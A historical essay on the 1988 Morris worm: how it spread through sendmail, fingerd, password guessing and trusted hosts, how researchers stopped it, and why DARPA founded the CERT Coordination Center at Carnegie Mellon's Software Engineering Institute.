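# The Founding of FIRST after the Morris Worm and the CERT Coordination Center

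## The Internet of 1988 and who was responsible for its security

On 2 November 1988, a program that copied itself from computer to computer disabled thousands of machines on the Internet, which was then a network for researchers. Within five weeks, the US Department of Defense had announced a standing center for such emergencies, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Other organizations set up similar teams, but when a second self-copying program spread in 1989, responders found that they could not share information fast enough. In 1990, eleven teams formed an association, which in 1992 became FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. What made the founding of FIRST possible, and how much of that applies to the people who now deal with incidents caused by AI systems?

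The historians Slayton and Clarke (2020), in *Trusting Infrastructure*, present this history as a story about trust. Engineers had designed the early Internet for a small community of researchers who trusted one another. By the time that trust failed, too many machines depended on the design for anyone to change it easily, so response teams formed to keep an insecure system in repair.

### A network of networks

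In June 1989 the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, reported in *Computer Security* that the Internet comprised more than 500 networks and more than 60,000 host computers, in the United States and overseas. A network here is a group of connected computers under one management, such as that of a campus or a federal agency. A host is a computer on such a network that runs programs for its users. In 1988 hosts were supercomputers, mainframes, minicomputers and workstations, but not desktop personal computers, and many people might share a single host. According to a National Science Foundation (NSF) newsletter, the Internet had over half a million users in October 1988, or about eight per host. They used it mostly for electronic mail, but also to transfer files and run jobs on distant supercomputers, generally without charge if the government sponsored their research.

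The growth was recent. In late 1983 the Internet had just over 50 networks. A database of hosts listed about 200 in 1982, about 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 in early 1989, so roughly two-thirds of the hosts had joined within two years. The Department of Defense's *News Briefing by Dr Raymond S Colladay* (1988), from two days after the program struck, includes a smaller figure of about 300. That figure counted research institutions, each of which could own many hosts; the University of California, Berkeley, had over 2,000.

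Three large networks served as backbones, the trunk lines to which smaller networks attached. The oldest was ARPANET, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up in 1969 to test packet switching. This technique splits a message into small units and sends each separately, so that many users can share one line. In the 1970s DARPA supported work on the Internet protocols, or TCP/IP, a common set of rules for passing messages between separate networks. These rules made a collection of networks into one Internet. By 1983 ARPANET carried so much traffic that the Defense Department moved its operational military users to a second network, MILNET, under the Defense Communications Agency. Machines known as mail bridges kept the two networks connected. Both were unclassified; classified systems were physically separate.

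NSFnet, the third backbone, dates from 1986, when the NSF linked its six supercomputing centers. Universities joined it through regional networks. By September 1988, about 13 of these connected some 290 campus networks to the backbone. Many of those campuses were also connected to ARPANET. Internet traffic could therefore get from a university to a military laboratory by several routes, and no single agency controlled them all.

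Other networks did not use the Internet protocols. The most important for this history ran on DECnet, the protocols of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. One of these was NASA's Space Physics Analysis Network (SPAN), in operation since 1981. NASA presentation slides from 1986 describe it as "run" by its users, through a working group. *The SPAN Cookbook* (Mason, Tencati and colleagues, 1990), a guide to sending mail from SPAN to the rest of the world, describes SPAN as part of a worldwide "DECnet Internet", together with its European counterpart, networks for high-energy physics, a network of Texas universities and one belonging to the US Geological Survey.

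A message could pass between the two internets only at a gateway, a host with the software for both, and the sender had to include the gateway in the address. Many hosts belonged to both internets. Nobody seems to have published a count of DECnet hosts for 1988, but Green and Sisson (1989) estimate in *The "Father Christmas Worm"* that a program released on DECnet that December reached 6,000 machines, which gives a minimum for the network's size. CERT/CC had been created in response to an emergency on the other internet, but the second emergency in this history, in 1989, took place on DECnet computers.

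### UNIX, patches and worms

A Berkeley researcher told GAO that about three-quarters of the computers on the Internet used some version of UNIX. UNIX is an operating system, the software that manages a computer and lets other programs run on it. AT&T owned the name, but Berkeley distributed its own version, and several manufacturers had based their systems on it. A flaw in one Berkeley program could therefore expose machines from competing companies to the same attack.

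A patch fixes such a flaw by changing the software. To make the change itself, a site needed the source code, which programmers write, and not just the object code, which a machine translates from it. Most vendors kept the source code to themselves. Berkeley usually supplied it and posted its patches on the network and on electronic bulletin boards, so a competent manager could fix a machine at once. Customers of other vendors sometimes waited for the next full revision of the system, which could take six to nine months.

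The vendors had reasons for being slow. Officials of one large company told GAO that it sold three or four computer designs, each with several versions of UNIX, so one repair required about a dozen patches. They added that a hasty patch could open a new hole, and that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. Berkeley's quicker method was also risky, because intruders could learn from a public patch where the hole was and attack sites that had not yet installed it.

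A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer over a network on its own. A virus, in the narrow sense, needs a person to carry it, usually unknowingly, for instance on a diskette. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* argues at some length that the program of November 1988 was a worm. GAO knew the distinction but used "virus" in deference to popular use. Most government papers of the time also use "virus", so "Internet virus" and "Internet worm" refer to the same program.

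### Why each site looked after itself

Each site was responsible for protecting the hosts it owned. GAO gives two reasons for this, both from the early years of ARPANET. The sites seemed best placed to judge how much security their systems needed, and DARPA, which existed to foster new research, had little interest in operating technology that already worked. A DARPA official added that decentralization had given the network the flexibility to grow. Each of the 500 networks also had its own management and an operations center that monitored its part of the Internet.

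On each host, a system manager controlled the passwords, kept track of program versions, installed patches and looked for signs of intruders. At research sites this was typically a researcher who did the job part-time, and it took time away from research. Managers also had reasons not to install revisions, which sometimes contained errors and could be expensive for a site without a maintenance contract. Some sites did not know who their system managers were. In the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), researchers and officials who met six days after the worm appeared complained that many operators had lacked the skill to recognize an attack or apply the cure. These were mostly experts who had just finished cleaning up, and they may have judged the operators harshly, but network users also told GAO that system managers' ability varied widely.

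Sites responsible for their own security could still be well protected. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, which worked on weapons, followed a regulation that required every host to defend its own connection to the network, and its staff equipped each machine to block and record improper attempts at entry. Most research sites had different priorities. William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of DARPA wrote in a memorandum of 8 November 1988, included in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), that highly secure systems relied on physical isolation, cleared staff and careful engineering, which reduced function and performance and increased cost. Research systems traded some of that security for better function and performance and lower cost, and the research community had accepted the added risk in order to work beyond the state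 of the art. Colladay, DARPA's director, had told reporters much the same four days earlier, saying that the agency had knowingly left some existing protective features out of the research network as "a cost trade".

### Trusted hosts

A UNIX feature called trusted hosts traded security for convenience. A user could keep a file on his computer that listed other computers. Anyone connecting from a listed machine could log in without a password, on the assumption that the other machine had already checked who the person was. This saved a good deal of typing within a laboratory, where the same few people moved among many machines all day. Users also disliked remembering a different password for each computer. Some sites discouraged the feature, while others kept it because it was convenient.

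When one computer had checked a user's identity, the computers that trusted it did not check again. An intruder who broke into the least secure computer in a group could therefore enter the others as a trusted user, and then any computers that trusted those. A Defense official told GAO that the arrangement was like an office building where visitors pass a guard at the entrance and then find many of the inner doors unlocked. The worm used these lists of trusted computers, among other methods, to spread.

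The setting extended trust between people to their machines, which was sensible while the people on both ends knew each other. Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the Internet protocols and of the commercial service MCI Mail, later said in Route Fifty's *Remembering MCI Mail* (2007) that "there was a high degree of trust" in the community where network mail developed. He was explaining why nobody in 1989 had thought of spam. He declined to call this trust naive, which is a reasonable view for a network of 200 hosts. But with 60,000 hosts and half a million users, a manager could know at most a tiny fraction of the people whose machines could reach his own.

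### The agencies

Five federal agencies operated research networks on the Internet and helped pay for it: DARPA, the NSF, the Department of Energy, NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services. In 1987, the White House science office estimated their share at about $50 million. Universities had spent hundreds of millions on local and regional networks, according to an official of a national consortium, so federal money probably gave the agencies less influence over the campuses than their prominence suggests.

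In the fall of 1987, representatives of the five agencies had formed the informal Federal Research Internet Coordinating Committee. GAO lists its aims as coordinating research, sharing resources, cutting costs and planning international connections, but does not mention security. GAO concluded that "No one agency or organization is responsible for overall management of the Internet." Responsibility was little clearer inside the Defense Department, where the team that reviewed the worm asked for a better definition of who was responsible for the security of ARPANET and of the Defense Data Network, the family of military networks that included MILNET.

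Six agencies recur in the events that followed.

| Agency | Its part in 1988 |
|---|---|
| DARPA | Paid for advanced research for the Defense Department; had created ARPANET and sponsored the Internet protocols |
| Defense Communications Agency | Operated MILNET and managed the Defense Data Network |
| NASA | Ran research networks on both sides, the Internet and DECnet, including SPAN |
| Department of Energy | Ran networks for its research programs and owned large laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos |
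| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Part of the Commerce Department, formerly the National Bureau of Standards; wrote security standards for unclassified federal computers |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Answered for the security of classified defense and national security information; its National Computer Security Center published the criteria for judging whether a system was secure |

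A statute made one agency responsible for the security of unclassified federal systems and another responsible for classified systems. A university's UNIX machine on NSFnet fell into neither category. It belonged to the university, and the only person with a duty to protect it was the system manager, who was often a researcher with other work to do.

### Response teams and constituencies

An incident is an event that harms, or could harm, the operation of computers or networks or the information on them. A response team helps a defined set of users prevent incidents and handle those that occur. Such teams are also called computer emergency response teams (CERTs) or computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs).

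The users whom a team serves are its constituency. Pethia and van Wyk, who both worked at CERT/CC, define the word in *Computer Emergency Response* (1990) as "a group with some common needs". The common element may be a network or a set of policies, as with the researchers on the Internet, or a technology, as with the owners of IBM mainframes. CERT/CC's constituency was of both kinds, since most Internet researchers used UNIX. Although the definition is loose, it means that a team knows before an emergency whom it has to help, and those people know whom to call. In the 1990s, Internet engineers in the GRIP Working Group drafted a description of what the public could expect of response teams. Their draft defines a response team as one that deals with incidents at sites "within a defined constituency".

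The Internet as a whole had no such team on 2 November 1988. According to a Defense Communications Agency account that GAO cites, people who found the worm on their machines did not know how or to whom to report it.

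## The Morris worm and how it was stopped

The worm ran only on VAX computers, made by Digital Equipment Corporation, and Sun-3 workstations, made by Sun Microsystems. The machines also had to be running Berkeley's version of UNIX or a system based on it. Research sites had many such machines. Within two days, programmers at MIT and Berkeley had decompiled the worm, reconstructing its source code from the machine code, so how it worked is known in detail.

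### How the worm spread

Spafford (1988) describes the steps of an infection in *The Internet Worm Program*. A copy of the worm on one machine first had to get another machine to accept its commands, which it could do in four ways. It then sent over a 99-line program, which the target machine compiled and ran. This program connected back to the attacking machine and fetched the rest of the worm.

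One way the worm got into machines was through sendmail, the program that delivers mail on UNIX machines. Sendmail had a debugging mode for testers that let the sender of a message name a set of commands as the recipient instead of a person. The worm switched this mode on and mailed in its commands. Many vendors and site managers left the mode available because sendmail was hard to set up without it. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports that several people had told Berkeley the mode was on by default, but that the next release of Berkeley UNIX still had it on.

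The worm also got in through fingerd, a program that answers requests for public information about a user, such as a telephone number. Fingerd set aside 512 bytes of memory for a request and did not check whether the request fitted. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra 24 overwrote the stored address of the computer's next instruction, so the computer ran instructions contained in the request itself. This worked only on the VAX. On a Sun-3, the request made fingerd crash. Seeley (1989), in *A Tour of the Worm*, adds that students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had used a similar flaw to break into machines in May 1988. The system administrator there noticed that fingerd had the same problem, but apparently Berkeley never logged a report of it. So people outside Berkeley had noticed both flaws months or years before the worm used them.

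The worm also guessed passwords. UNIX kept encrypted passwords in a file that any user could read. Reversing the encryption was impractical, but the worm could encrypt a guess the same way and compare the results, and no security log recorded its failures. It tried the account name, the account name doubled or reversed, and the user's names, then a list of 432 words, and finally the machine's spelling dictionary. In his 2003 paper *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford recalls that some sites found over half of their passwords broken this way. When the worm broke a password, it tried it on the same user's accounts on other machines, since people often used one password everywhere.

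The worm read the lists of trusted hosts, which gave it the names of machines to attack and a way into many of them.

The worm did harm because too many copies ran at once. It did not delete or alter users' files or send the passwords it had guessed to anyone.

### Why machines filled with copies

The author had tried to prevent this. Each new copy looked for another copy already running on the same machine. If one answered, the two exchanged random numbers, in effect tossing a coin, and the loser set a flag that would make it quit. This check failed for several reasons:

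- One new copy in seven skipped the check and could run indefinitely. Spafford thinks this was probably a precaution against defenders who might run a decoy that answered like a worm.
- A copy that lost the toss kept working until it had tried more than ten words from its password list. Seeley calculates that this took at least 15 minutes, during which it attacked at least eight other hosts.
- Only one copy on a machine could listen for newcomers. If several copies started within a few seconds of each other, all but one failed to become the listener, and no later check could remove them.
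- On a busy machine the exchange of numbers could time out, which also left both copies running. The check therefore worked worst on the machines that needed it most.
- A new copy did not inherit its parent's record of infected machines, so it soon attacked the machine it had come from.

Eichin took a hurried early draft to the post-mortem meeting of 8 November, and the National Computer Security Center printed it in the proceedings. According to the draft, the worm made the check only one time in fifteen, so fourteen copies in fifteen would have skipped it. The accepted figure is that one in seven skipped it, which Spafford, Seeley, and the finished paper by Eichin and Rochlis all give. The number fifteen comes from a neighboring routine, which one time in fifteen tried to send a single byte to a Berkeley computer named ernie and failed because of a programming error. Eichin probably confused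 the two.

Even at one in seven, far too many copies skipped the check. Spafford reports that a computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 attacks through fingerd in seven and a half hours. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 copies would have skipped the check, not counting those that survived for other reasons.

Seeley recorded what this did to his department's main computer at the University of Utah. The machine's load, the average number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that hour. Half an hour after the infection it was 5, and after 72 minutes it was 16. Five minutes later the machine reached its limit of 100 active processes and nobody could use it. Jeff Forys, a staff member, killed all the copies of the worm, but 21 minutes later the load was 27, and he shut the machine down.

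### Robert Morris

Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the worm. His father was chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center. The *New York Times* named Morris on Saturday, 5 November. Federal prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which had never been used in a case involving a worm. Morris did not deny writing and releasing the program, but argued that he had not intended damage and that the losses were below the law's threshold. A jury in Syracuse, New York, found him guilty on 22 January 1990. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of a little over $10,000. An appeals court upheld the verdict, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

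The program supports part of his defense. Someone who wanted to bring machines to a halt is unlikely to have written a check against reinfection, and the overload exposed the worm within hours. Spafford concluded that the author had not understood how fast it would multiply. But the worm also disguised itself as an ordinary command program, encrypted its text and erased its files, so Morris evidently meant it to spread widely and be hard to stop. Seeley thought an unfinished version might have escaped early, but he did not consider the author innocent.

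### From Wednesday evening to Friday evening

All times are Eastern Standard Time. Mail logs at Cornell show the worm running at 5:02 p.m. on Wednesday, 2 November, though some investigators thought it started from a publicly accessible machine at MIT. By 9 p.m., people at Stanford University and the RAND Corporation had noticed it. At 10:04 it entered a gateway computer at Berkeley, where Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley saw an unusual load. By 11:40 the Berkeley staff understood the attacks through sendmail and trusted hosts and were switching off network services.

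Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center, who was with the Berkeley group that night, posted the first public warning to a mailing list on Internet protocols at 2:28 a.m. on Thursday. The National Computer Security Center gives a time three hours earlier, apparently because of a time-zone error. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, estimated that about 1,000 hosts were infected by 4 a.m. By then the network was so overloaded that the worm was spreading more slowly.

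Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted a patch for sendmail just before 6 a.m., 13 hours after the worm first ran. He also advised system managers to rename the programs that compile and link software, because the worm needed both to assemble itself on a new machine. Renaming them worked against all four kinds of attack, but it inconvenienced programmers.

During the morning, many sites disconnected themselves. At 11:30 the Defense Communications Agency closed the mail bridges between ARPANET and MILNET and kept them closed for almost a day. The worm's traffic looked like ordinary activity, so the agency's monitoring centers had not detected it and learned of the worm from telephone calls.

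At 2:50 p.m., staff at Purdue University found that machines with the new sendmail patch had become infected again. At about 6 p.m., Ron Hoffmann of MIT noticed an attack from a machine whose sendmail was safe, and the name under which the worm was running pointed to fingerd. His colleague Bill Sommerfeld deduced how the overflow worked and proved it with a harmless imitation that sent back the word "Bozo!". MIT telephoned Berkeley, and Bostic posted a patch for fingerd at 10:18 p.m. An hour earlier, Purdue had confirmed a simpler defense that took one command and no source code. If a manager created a directory named "sh" where the worm assembled itself, the worm could not create its own file of that name.

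The patches closed the holes, but nobody knew whether the worm had hidden something on the infected machines that would do damage later. To find out, the teams at MIT and Berkeley decompiled it overnight. MIT finished at 5 a.m. on Friday and Berkeley at 9 a.m., and neither team found anything of the kind. Bostic's last set of patches, at about 5 p.m., included joke corrections to the worm's own errors. By that evening most sites were free of the worm. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, which had put a protected machine on the network as bait, still caught a live copy at 12:30 a.m., and monitors recorded occasional attacks until early December.

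### Counting the damage

The best-known figure for the worm's spread is 6,000 computers. It comes from a Thursday night interview in which two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the Internet had about 60,000 hosts and that perhaps 10 percent of MIT's 2,000 were infected. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 percent "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole Internet and got 6,000. Some explained the calculation, but others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

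Even if the guess was right for MIT, the calculation wrongly assumes that every site had the same share of VAX and Sun-3 machines running Berkeley UNIX. Ohio State University, for example, escaped entirely because the worm could not run on any of the machines it found there. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet told GAO that a more accurate estimate was 1,000 to 3,000 machines, or 2 to 5 percent of all hosts. His estimate draws on reports from more than one site, but it may be low. A message from Stanford claimed that the worm had reached most of about 2,500 UNIX machines on that campus alone, though this was one person's impression during the cleanup. No one made an official count, partly because no organization was responsible for making one.

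The same researcher put the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. This range is too wide to be very useful, and its lower end is almost certainly too low. NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its own loss at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated $100,000, which together exceed that figure. Most of the cost was staff time, which did not depend much on the number of infected machines. The Ballistic Research Laboratory spent about 500 hours on the worm, although only one or two of its hosts had been reached.

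### Where communication failed

Since the worm arrived through the mail program, many sites turned off their mail. MIT's Media Laboratory did so early on Thursday and notified its users that mail would stay off until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". The worm could still enter these sites through fingerd or a guessed password, and Bostic's patches could no longer reach them by mail. The shutdowns also disrupted mail to other sites, because messages often passed through several computers on their way. An early warning that Spafford mailed from Purdue at 8:18 a.m. on Thursday reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m.

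Disconnecting from the network was more defensible. Eichin and Rochlis concede that full isolation stopped the worm, and it was easy to do. Livermore cut its connections, handed out a memo at its gates, explained the fixes to a meeting of 300 people and had its machines running again by noon on Thursday, local time. But it could do this because its staff were in contact with Berkeley by telephone. Sites without such contacts lost access to the fixes when they disconnected to keep out the worm.

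The most serious delay affected a warning from Harvard. Morris had telephoned Andy Sudduth there, and at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday Sudduth posted an anonymous message with three steps for stopping the worm, including a correct account of the flaw in fingerd. The message was held up because the worm had put a computer that relayed mail to the list out of service. The chronology from the post-mortem meeting gives the delay in reaching MIT as 26 hours, but the time stamps on the message, which Eichin and Rochlis reproduce, show that it arrived at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, after about 50 hours. Prompt delivery could have saved some 16 hours, since nobody else circulated a description of the fingerd attack until Thursday evening. However, the message came from a false address and ended with the hope that it was a hoax, so a careful manager could well have ignored it.

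Other discoveries did not spread promptly, for more ordinary reasons. Edward Wang of Berkeley worked out the fingerd attack shortly after 8 a.m. on Thursday and mailed his explanation to Karels, who did not see it for about 12 hours. Two programmers at Purdue solved the problem independently, but a mail system error kept their message from leaving the university. According to Spafford, Berkeley and MIT had known since the early morning that patching sendmail was not enough but had not announced it, so Purdue found out only when its machines were reinfected.

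Researchers from Los Alamos National Laboratory told the post-mortem meeting that most of the information they received was inaccurate and seldom corrected. Nontechnical staff passed messages to one another until the technical staff could no longer interpret them. The laboratory did not receive its first patch until Thursday evening. It then had to choose between conflicting fixes without knowing who had written them, and it had no UNIX expert on site who could judge which ones worked.

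Even experts had trouble judging whether a fix could be trusted. Bostic's patch altered the program that handled everyone's mail, and an intruder could have sent out a false one under his name. The National Computer Security Center recorded that there was no way to confirm where a fix came from or whether it contained malicious code. A genuine fix could also be faulty. With Bostic's first patch, the debugging mode could still be turned on by accident, and he had to correct it five hours later.

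### The old boy network

People who managed to get help usually got it from someone they already knew, through what participants called the old boy network. The MIT group telephoned Milo Medin at NASA, who told them what he had learned and referred them to Yee and the Berkeley group. Spafford forwarded Bostic's patch to more than 30 site administrators, most of whom had not yet heard of the worm. The group exchanged findings all day and became a mailing list named phage, which grew to over 300 people. Even the public mailing list depended on such contacts. The Berkeley staff said the only way to get a message through it quickly was to call Mark Lottor at SRI International, the research institute that ran the list, and ask him to push the queue through by hand.

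Acquaintance helped because it gave managers information they could not get from the network. A manager who knew Bostic knew whom to call, could recognize his voice and had reason to trust his patch. The exchange of decompiled code between MIT and Berkeley, at 5:45 on Friday morning, shows how much depended on acquaintance. The person who answered Bostic's telephone suspected that the callers were really the worm's author. The callers gave him an MIT number that he could look up in the Internet's public directory, and he agreed to the exchange without calling it.

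By luck, Berkeley's annual UNIX workshop began that Thursday, so about 40 leading system administrators and programmers were in town, and some of them helped decompile the worm. Skill and access mattered as well as friendship. All the sites that made quick progress had the UNIX source code, which most customers of commercial vendors did not have.

The people who solved the problem were mostly at universities, and the government officials at the post-mortem meeting acknowledged this. The officials recommended keeping up relations with the old boy network and noted that its cooperation would depend on its trust. Their recommendations soon fed into plans for a permanent center. Eichin and Rochlis also thought the network had worked well, but wrote that it "can't be formalized".

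It worked much less well for those outside it. Spafford wrote later that month that many site administrators had learned of the worm from newspapers or television. The software vendors, whose customers needed the patches, had no one at the post-mortem meeting. Invitations to that meeting went out much as the patches had. Eichin and Rochlis heard about it indirectly at 2 a.m. and flew to Baltimore five hours later. Spafford was invited at the last moment, could not attend and never learned who had suggested him. More than three weeks after the worm appeared, some sites had still not reconnected to the Internet.

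## Why DARPA created the CERT Coordination Center

When the post-mortem meeting opened at the National Computer Security Center on 8 November 1988, most sites had been free of the worm for four days. The over 75 attendees agreed unanimously on eleven recommendations. The first was to create a permanent center to coordinate the response to future attacks, and on 6 December DARPA announced that it had set one up. The attendees had wanted NIST and the NSA to support the center jointly, but DARPA put it at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Most of the people who ran it had played no part in stopping the worm.

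### What the meeting recommended

The researchers who had stopped the worm were a small minority at the meeting. Of the about 70 people on the National Computer Security Center's printed attendance list, roughly half gave the NSA's address at Fort Meade, Maryland, and most of the others worked for the armed services, the Defense and Energy departments, the FBI or the CIA. Six came from universities or the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics. The unanimous vote is therefore good evidence of what government security officials wanted, but weaker evidence of what the research community wanted.

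The coordination center was meant to give site managers one place to report problems and get solutions. It would also keep a record of past attacks, and it might grow into a national command center for government and private networks. Attendees at the meeting wanted service around the clock but thought staff could answer by beeper at night.

Participants at the meeting separately recommended a response team. Analyzing a worm takes detailed knowledge of the operating system it runs on, and no permanent staff could know every system well enough. The participants therefore wanted someone to line up specialists in advance so the right ones could start work quickly in an emergency.

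Participants at the meeting also wanted an emergency channel that did not depend on the Internet. During the attack, the patches had traveled over the same network as the worm, and if that network had failed, the researchers would have had no way to distribute them. The proposed remedy was a bank of telephone lines connected to digital tape recorders, which would continuously play status reports, along with patches in binary form, to anyone who called.

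Site managers had been unable to tell which patches to trust, so participants at the meeting asked for standard procedures for checking them. They also asked who would be liable if a patch did damage, and wanted a "good samaritan exclusion" to protect people who published patches in good faith.

The recommendation to stay on good terms with the old boy network was partly a matter of necessity, because a center that these researchers distrusted would have had little access to the skills it needed.

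The other six recommendations were less important for what followed. They covered a single government contact for the press, a central file of infection reports, law enforcement involvement, training for system operators, common tools for analysis, and new rules for backups. Backups were usually copies of a whole disk, which would have preserved the worm.

### DARPA's own proposal

DARPA had begun to plan separately. Its director, Raymond Colladay, told reporters on 4 November that he had started a study of the attack that day, according to a Department of Defense transcript. On 8 November, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, both listed as attendees of the post-mortem meeting, sent Colladay a memorandum proposing a National Computer Infection Action Team.

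The memorandum is in the Department of Defense's after-action file. The team would coordinate the response to attacks, serve as a place for discussing prevention, and deal with rumors. The last function came from experience in May 1988, when a warning of an imminent virus caused a lot of defensive work at many sites before it turned out to be a hoax. In November, DARPA reused many of the procedures from that episode.

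Scherlis and Squires proposed three levels. Senior officials at the top would have the authority to get things done quickly, and a middle group would provide support within the government. The most important level would consist of "Associates", elite programmers from industry, government and research. They would serve limited terms after a formal selection, so that an appointment would be a professional distinction and new people would keep joining. A small permanent staff would collect information and keep the members in touch.

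The team would have a mailbox on the network, a toll-free telephone number and two computers. One computer would be on the Internet. The other would connect only to the first, through a protected link, and members could reach it by telephone if the Internet failed. This second computer served the same purpose as the meeting's tape recorders and was probably more useful, because members could send information as well as receive it.

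The two DARPA officials were also more explicit about the risk of replacing an informal system that had worked. They wrote that any formal mechanism "must be at least as efficient as the current process", and that people would discuss security holes at their own sites only with a team they trusted to respect their privacy. They listed the NSA, NIST, the NSF and the FBI among the agencies that should take part, but did not propose that any one of them run the team or suggest where it should be located.

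### The agreement of mid-November

In the best-known account, the SEI became involved through a chance meeting. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988*, published more than 25 years later, says that Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, ran into Larry Druffel, the SEI's director, on 14 November, and that they agreed to start a response team in Pittsburgh. Druffel (2017), in *A Technical History of the SEI*, instead writes that DARPA's managers expected worse attacks and asked the institute to propose a way for experts to work together on them. He adds elsewhere that the request followed a series of meetings in Washington. He cites his own and Scherlis's private recollections for the agreement with DARPA's deputy director.

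The accounts are compatible, since Fields and Druffel could have settled by chance what their staffs were already discussing. The agreement apparently involved little paperwork. Richard Pethia, the center's first manager, called it "a handshake agreement" in a 2010 interview quoted by Slayton and Clarke. DARPA and the institute worked out a charter over the following weeks.

Documents from the time support the date, though not the chance encounter. GAO reported in June 1989 that DARPA had established the team in mid-November. The Defense Department's internal review team on the worm met on 14 November, or on 15 November according to a letter in the review's file. Its members included Fields and Patrick Gallagher, the director of the National Computer Security Center, who both cleared the team's report by telephone on 18 November. The report mentions a prototype center that the SEI was starting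 for DARPA, so the work had probably begun by then.

The same report recommends a national center sponsored jointly by NIST and the National Computer Security Center, with technical help from DARPA. The center was to have staff on duty day and night, quick access to senior officials, emergency communications and a way to authenticate the source of corrections. The SEI's prototype was to be its "design model". The Department of Defense thus had two centers in mind, a small one that DARPA could start at once and a larger one for NIST and the NSA to build later. Fields's agreement with Druffel was, at least on paper, consistent with the review team's recommendations.

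DARPA's small center was well ahead of the proposed national center. A stamp on the review team's report shows that it reached the Secretary of Defense's office on 5 December, one day before DARPA's announcement. The report came with a draft letter asking the Secretary of Commerce, whose department included NIST, to cooperate. A draft press release about the national center was still under discussion on 12 December, when the Deputy Secretary of Defense wanted the department's chief spokesman to review it. GAO's June 1989 account of the measures taken since the worm listed no joint national center. NIST was instead holding meetings to develop a model that individual agencies could use to set up their own centers.

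### Public Law 100-235

The meeting's participants specified that all their recommendations had to stay within Public Law 100-235, the Computer Security Act of 1987. The National Computer Security Center summarized the law as making NIST responsible for unclassified systems and the NSA for classified ones. According to GAO, NIST wrote its standards with technical advice from the NSA. The meeting's proposals involved both kinds of system, so neither agency could carry them out alone.

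This explains why officials wanted a joint center but not why DARPA created one, since neither summary mentions a role for DARPA. The law may have helped DARPA indirectly. A joint center needed the agreement of two cabinet departments, while DARPA could make an arrangement with an institute it already sponsored. The university machines the worm hit also belonged to neither category in the law, so a center for researchers did not have to take over any agency's legal duties. These are inferences from how the agencies divided their work, and none of the November and December documents cites the law as a reason for choosing the SEI.

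The law also did not prevent the two agencies from working together or rule out a joint center, though one would have been slow to set up. By 14 November the National Computer Security Center was preparing a detailed plan with NIST to carry out the recommendations. On 2 December the two agencies held a meeting of UNIX vendors and users that included the companies absent on 8 November.

### Sponsorship and trust

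The best-documented explanation for DARPA's choice of the SEI is their existing relationship. When it announced the team, DARPA (1988) described the institute as a federally funded research and development center, which is an organization outside the government that does research for it under a long-term agreement. DARPA said that it sponsored the SEI and that the Air Force administered the arrangement. It added that the institute had close ties to the Defense Department, industry and researchers. It also described computer security as "primarily a software problem" and therefore part of the institute's job of moving new software technology into defense systems.

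DARPA may have had reasons for choosing Carnegie Mellon that it did not give in its press release. Scherlis had worked at Carnegie Mellon before he joined DARPA, and he later returned there. No source says that this influenced the decision, but it would fit with the events of early November, when people turned first to those they knew. Expertise in the worm was evidently not the main consideration, since Berkeley and MIT had better candidates.

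The role of trust in DARPA's decision is harder to assess. Druffel lists the principles that DARPA and the SEI agreed on. The center would be "a non-government entity, a neutral broker", with no regulatory authority. It would rely on existing relationships of trust and on DARPA's standing among researchers, and would have agreements to "bypass bureaucracy". By Druffel's account, DARPA chose a university institute because researchers and vendors would be more willing to report their security weaknesses to it than to a government office.

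The list relies on the memories of two people who helped found the center, and the center's later success may have influenced those memories. Scherlis's memorandum of 8 November shows that trust was a concern from the beginning. But there is no record that researchers refused to work with the NSA or NIST, and the six who attended the meeting voted for a joint center. The concern about trust explains why DARPA wanted a body that depended on voluntary cooperation, but it does not show that researchers would have rejected the alternative.

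### The break-ins of late November

Another emergency followed the worm that month. On 21 November, *Big Guns Take Aim At Virus* (Government Computer News, 1988) described Defense Department and NIST security officials as "scrambling to head off further attacks". On 28 November, system managers at the Mitre Corporation, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, discovered that an intruder had been in one of their computers, perhaps since 3 November. He had come in from a series of university systems. The Pentagon responded by cutting the mail bridges between MILNET and ARPANET, as it had during the worm.

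Time's *Another Infection* reported that the intruder had reached only unclassified material and damaged none of it. The disconnection inconvenienced many more people than the break-in did. *Pentagon May Restore Computer Network Ties* (Galperin, 1988), citing the *New York Times*, reported that mail between the networks stopped and that system managers who asked why were told there was a technical problem. Clifford Stoll learned the real reason the next day by calling friends, and then posted bulletins on ARPANET. He suspected an overreaction.

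The Defense Communications Agency gave a different account. In a statement quoted by Stars and Stripes (1988), it said it was using the disconnection to study what happened when the bridges were closed, and expected to reopen them by Thursday. Several security experts had heard that the intruder was the cause. Both may be true, since the agency could have closed the bridges because of the intruder and also measured the effects. But less than four weeks after the worm, users had again received their most reliable information through personal contacts, and this time an official explanation had misled them.

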